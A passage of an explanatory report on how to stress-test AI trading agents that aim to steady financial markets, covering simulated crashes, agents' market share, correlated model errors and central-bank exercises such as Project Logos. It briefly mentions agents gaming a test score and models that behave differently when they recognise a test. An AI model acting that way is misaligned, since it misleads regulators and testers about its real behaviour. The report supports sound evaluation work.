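By this measure, the damping agents in the loop-gain example, which made up 20% of trading, reduce the move by 71%. The tester should also compare stabilising agents with ordinary profit-seeking ones, since a firm would probably use those instead.

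Both runs must use the same random events, as in Moghaddasi's wildfire experiment. Most simulators draw random numbers from a single sequence, so if the agent's presence causes one extra draw, every later random event changes. *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by computing each random number from the time step, the participant and the purpose of the draw. A random trader who buys in step 40 of one run therefore also buys in step 40 of the other, whatever anyone else has done.

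Lu and colleagues simulate a market with a market maker, a heavily indebted trader and several others. In step 8 of 96, an outside account sells 160 to 240 units at once. The asset's true value never changes, so the entire fall in price comes from selling and the reactions to it. The researchers can switch on those reactions separately, including forced sales and the market maker pulling back.

They used the market to test whether a language model could choose correctly between making the indebted trader sell some of its holdings before the shock and placing a standing offer to buy. The better choice depends on what is driving the crash. In 24 new markets, one model's average loss from choosing badly fell by 57% when it could first experiment on a copy of the market, though the uncertainty was large. A firm could use the same approach to decide whether an agent should buy in a crash or borrow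 less beforehand.

Because the asset's underlying value is constant in CrashGym, buying after the shock is usually sensible. A stabiliser should also be tested on shocks in which the price ought to fall. *FinEvo* (2026), another simulated market, changes the news and the underlying value and makes trading harder, all at the same time. Ideally, both kinds of shock would begin with the same price fall, so an agent could not pass by always buying or never buying.

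The test also needs more than one measure. In Ross and colleagues' market, language models kept the price closer to its true value when commentary was neutral, but volatility rose with their share of trading. A tester who measured only volatility would have judged the models a failure despite the more accurate price.

Changing one feature of the test at a time can expose each weakness:

| Failure | Closest observed case | What to change in the test |
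|---|---|---|
| Overcorrection | Language models crowding onto an idle server | Raise the agents' share towards 100%; delay their prices |
| Defending a wrong price | The pound in 1992; language models misled by commentary | Replace forced selling with real bad news |
| Gaming the score | A boat-racing program, but no market stabiliser | Add calm days on which there is nothing to stabilise |
| Exploitation | Speculation against the pound; a greedy agent in a fishery | Train an opponent to profit from the agent |
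| Running out of money | The fast traders of May 2010 | Enlarge the shock; let lenders raise margins |
| Losing the trained behaviour | Language models' refusals after further training | Repeat the test after every update |

### What a test of one agent misses

The agents' share deserves particular attention because it can reverse the result. Suppose ordinary agents react to price moves with +1.2 and stabilising agents with −1.2. If s is the stabilising agents' share of trading, the loop gain is

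g = 1.2 × (1 − s) − 1.2 × s = 1.2 − 2.4s.

When stabilisers have a 5% share, g is 1.08 and they are too few to stop a runaway. At 50%, the reactions cancel out. At 100%, g is −1.2 and the swings grow. The market is stable only when the share is between about 8% and 92%. Testing a single agent would give −1.2 in every case, so the tester could not tell which of these markets the agent would join.

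Averaging across models also removes only part of their error. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading problems and measured the part of each trade that the gap between price and value did not explain. The variance of this part was 0.021 for a single model. Because the models shared some of their errors, like the agents in Meng and Chen's model, averaging any number of them would still leave a variance of at least about 0.010.

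Ross and colleagues found that more capable models were more alike, and that models from different companies were no less alike than models from the same company. This pattern is less certain, because the 21 pairs they compared all came from the same seven models.

The fishery experiment in *Social Priors* gives more direct evidence that testing a single prosocial agent among reference agents can miss failures that appear when the whole group is prosocial. Five reference agents could sustain the lake. When a prosocial agent, created by further training, replaced one of them, 14 of 15 groups lasted the full twelve months, but only 6 of 15 did when all five agents were prosocial. Some of the trained agents failed to answer in the required format, which may explain part of the difference.

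*AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a similar result for fairness. In simplified simulations of lending, every agent passed its own fairness check, but together the agents disadvantaged one group of borrowers.

A regulator cannot cause a crash in a real market to see how agents respond, so it also needs a way to monitor them in normal times. Ordinary volatility is a poor guide, as it rose only from 19.5% to 19.7% in Kohli's simulation when agents held 15% of the market, even though they made extreme falls much worse. Kohli therefore built an index from the agents' combined trades, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices. Across 240 simulated economies, the index from the first half of each simulation explained just over half of the variation in extreme falls in the second half, while the concentration of AI providers explained almost none.

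The index can be calculated from totals alone, so brokers could report those without revealing any client's trades. Nobody seems to have tried this yet. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had applied a market-wide measure of herding to live trading by agents. Until someone does, simulations are the main evidence, and *Agentic Trading* (2026) suggests treating them as a source of hypotheses.

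### Stress tests for agents

Central banks already run stress tests on banks, and Hall made three proposals for adapting them to AI traders.

Testers should search for the scenarios that make an agent fail, because a small change in input can sometimes sharply change a neural network's output. In Hall's example, an image classifier correctly recognised a panda, then confidently called it a gibbon after a change to the pixels that no human could see. A tiny change in prices might similarly switch an agent from buying to selling heavily, so testing only price falls of 5% and 10% could miss a failure at 7%.

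Hall also wants tests to show how an agent responds to shocks, including any hidden tendency to enlarge them, as well as whether its firm survives. The tests should continue after deployment, in case forgetting or opponent shaping changes the agent's behaviour.

Looking for hidden tendencies is the hardest of these, because an agent might recognise a test. Breeden cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real situations. Realistic scenarios and comparisons with the agent's live trades would help, but neither can rule out such a difference.

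The Bank of England's first system-wide exploratory scenario is a model for testing many firms together. The Bank (2024) asked roughly 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and other firms how they would act during an imagined two-week shock to global markets. In the scenario, British government bond yields rose by 1.15 percentage points, the extra yield on corporate bonds rose by 1.3 points, and a hedge fund failed.

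In the first round, each firm worked out its losses and described its response day by day. The Bank combined the answers, made the scenario worse to reflect them, and asked the firms whether they would now act differently. This second round matters most for stability because firms see the effect of their combined reactions.

The firms' actions amplified the shock. Many expected to borrow extra money from banks that did not plan to lend it. In the market for sterling corporate bonds, sellers moved so much faster than buyers that the Bank expected a "jump to illiquidity". Investors who might have bought countercyclically were slow to enter.

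The exercise also showed how stabilising one market can move pressure elsewhere. After the 2022 crisis, regulators told the funds that pension schemes borrow through to hold larger reserves, which helped steady the government bond market. But when the funds used those reserves and asked the schemes to refill them, some schemes sold corporate bonds to raise the money.

The Bank calls the results hypothetical. They depend on what firms said they would do and on the positions they held in October 2023. By the time the report appeared, hedge funds had gone from lending cash against government bonds to borrowing heavily against them. With AI agents, a regulator could run the software itself in each round instead of asking its owner to predict what it would do, though the result would apply only to the version tested. A second exercise, begun in December 2025, concerns private markets, according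 to the Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario* page.

The closest official attempt to put language models in such a test is Project Logos. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, launched it in June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. A short summary, also called BIS's *Project Logos*, lists five aims:

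- observe how the language-model agents behave
- compare them with rule-based agents
- identify what makes their decisions alike
- examine amplification under stress
- explore ways to change their behaviour

The last aim could include stabilising prompts or rewards. Breeden said the work could also explore whether agents' objectives can include public policy goals and whether markets need new guardrails.

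BIS plans to publish a working prototype and a report, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Because the agents will choose portfolios, the project may reveal more about how they crowd into the same assets over weeks or months than about how they trade in a five-minute crash.
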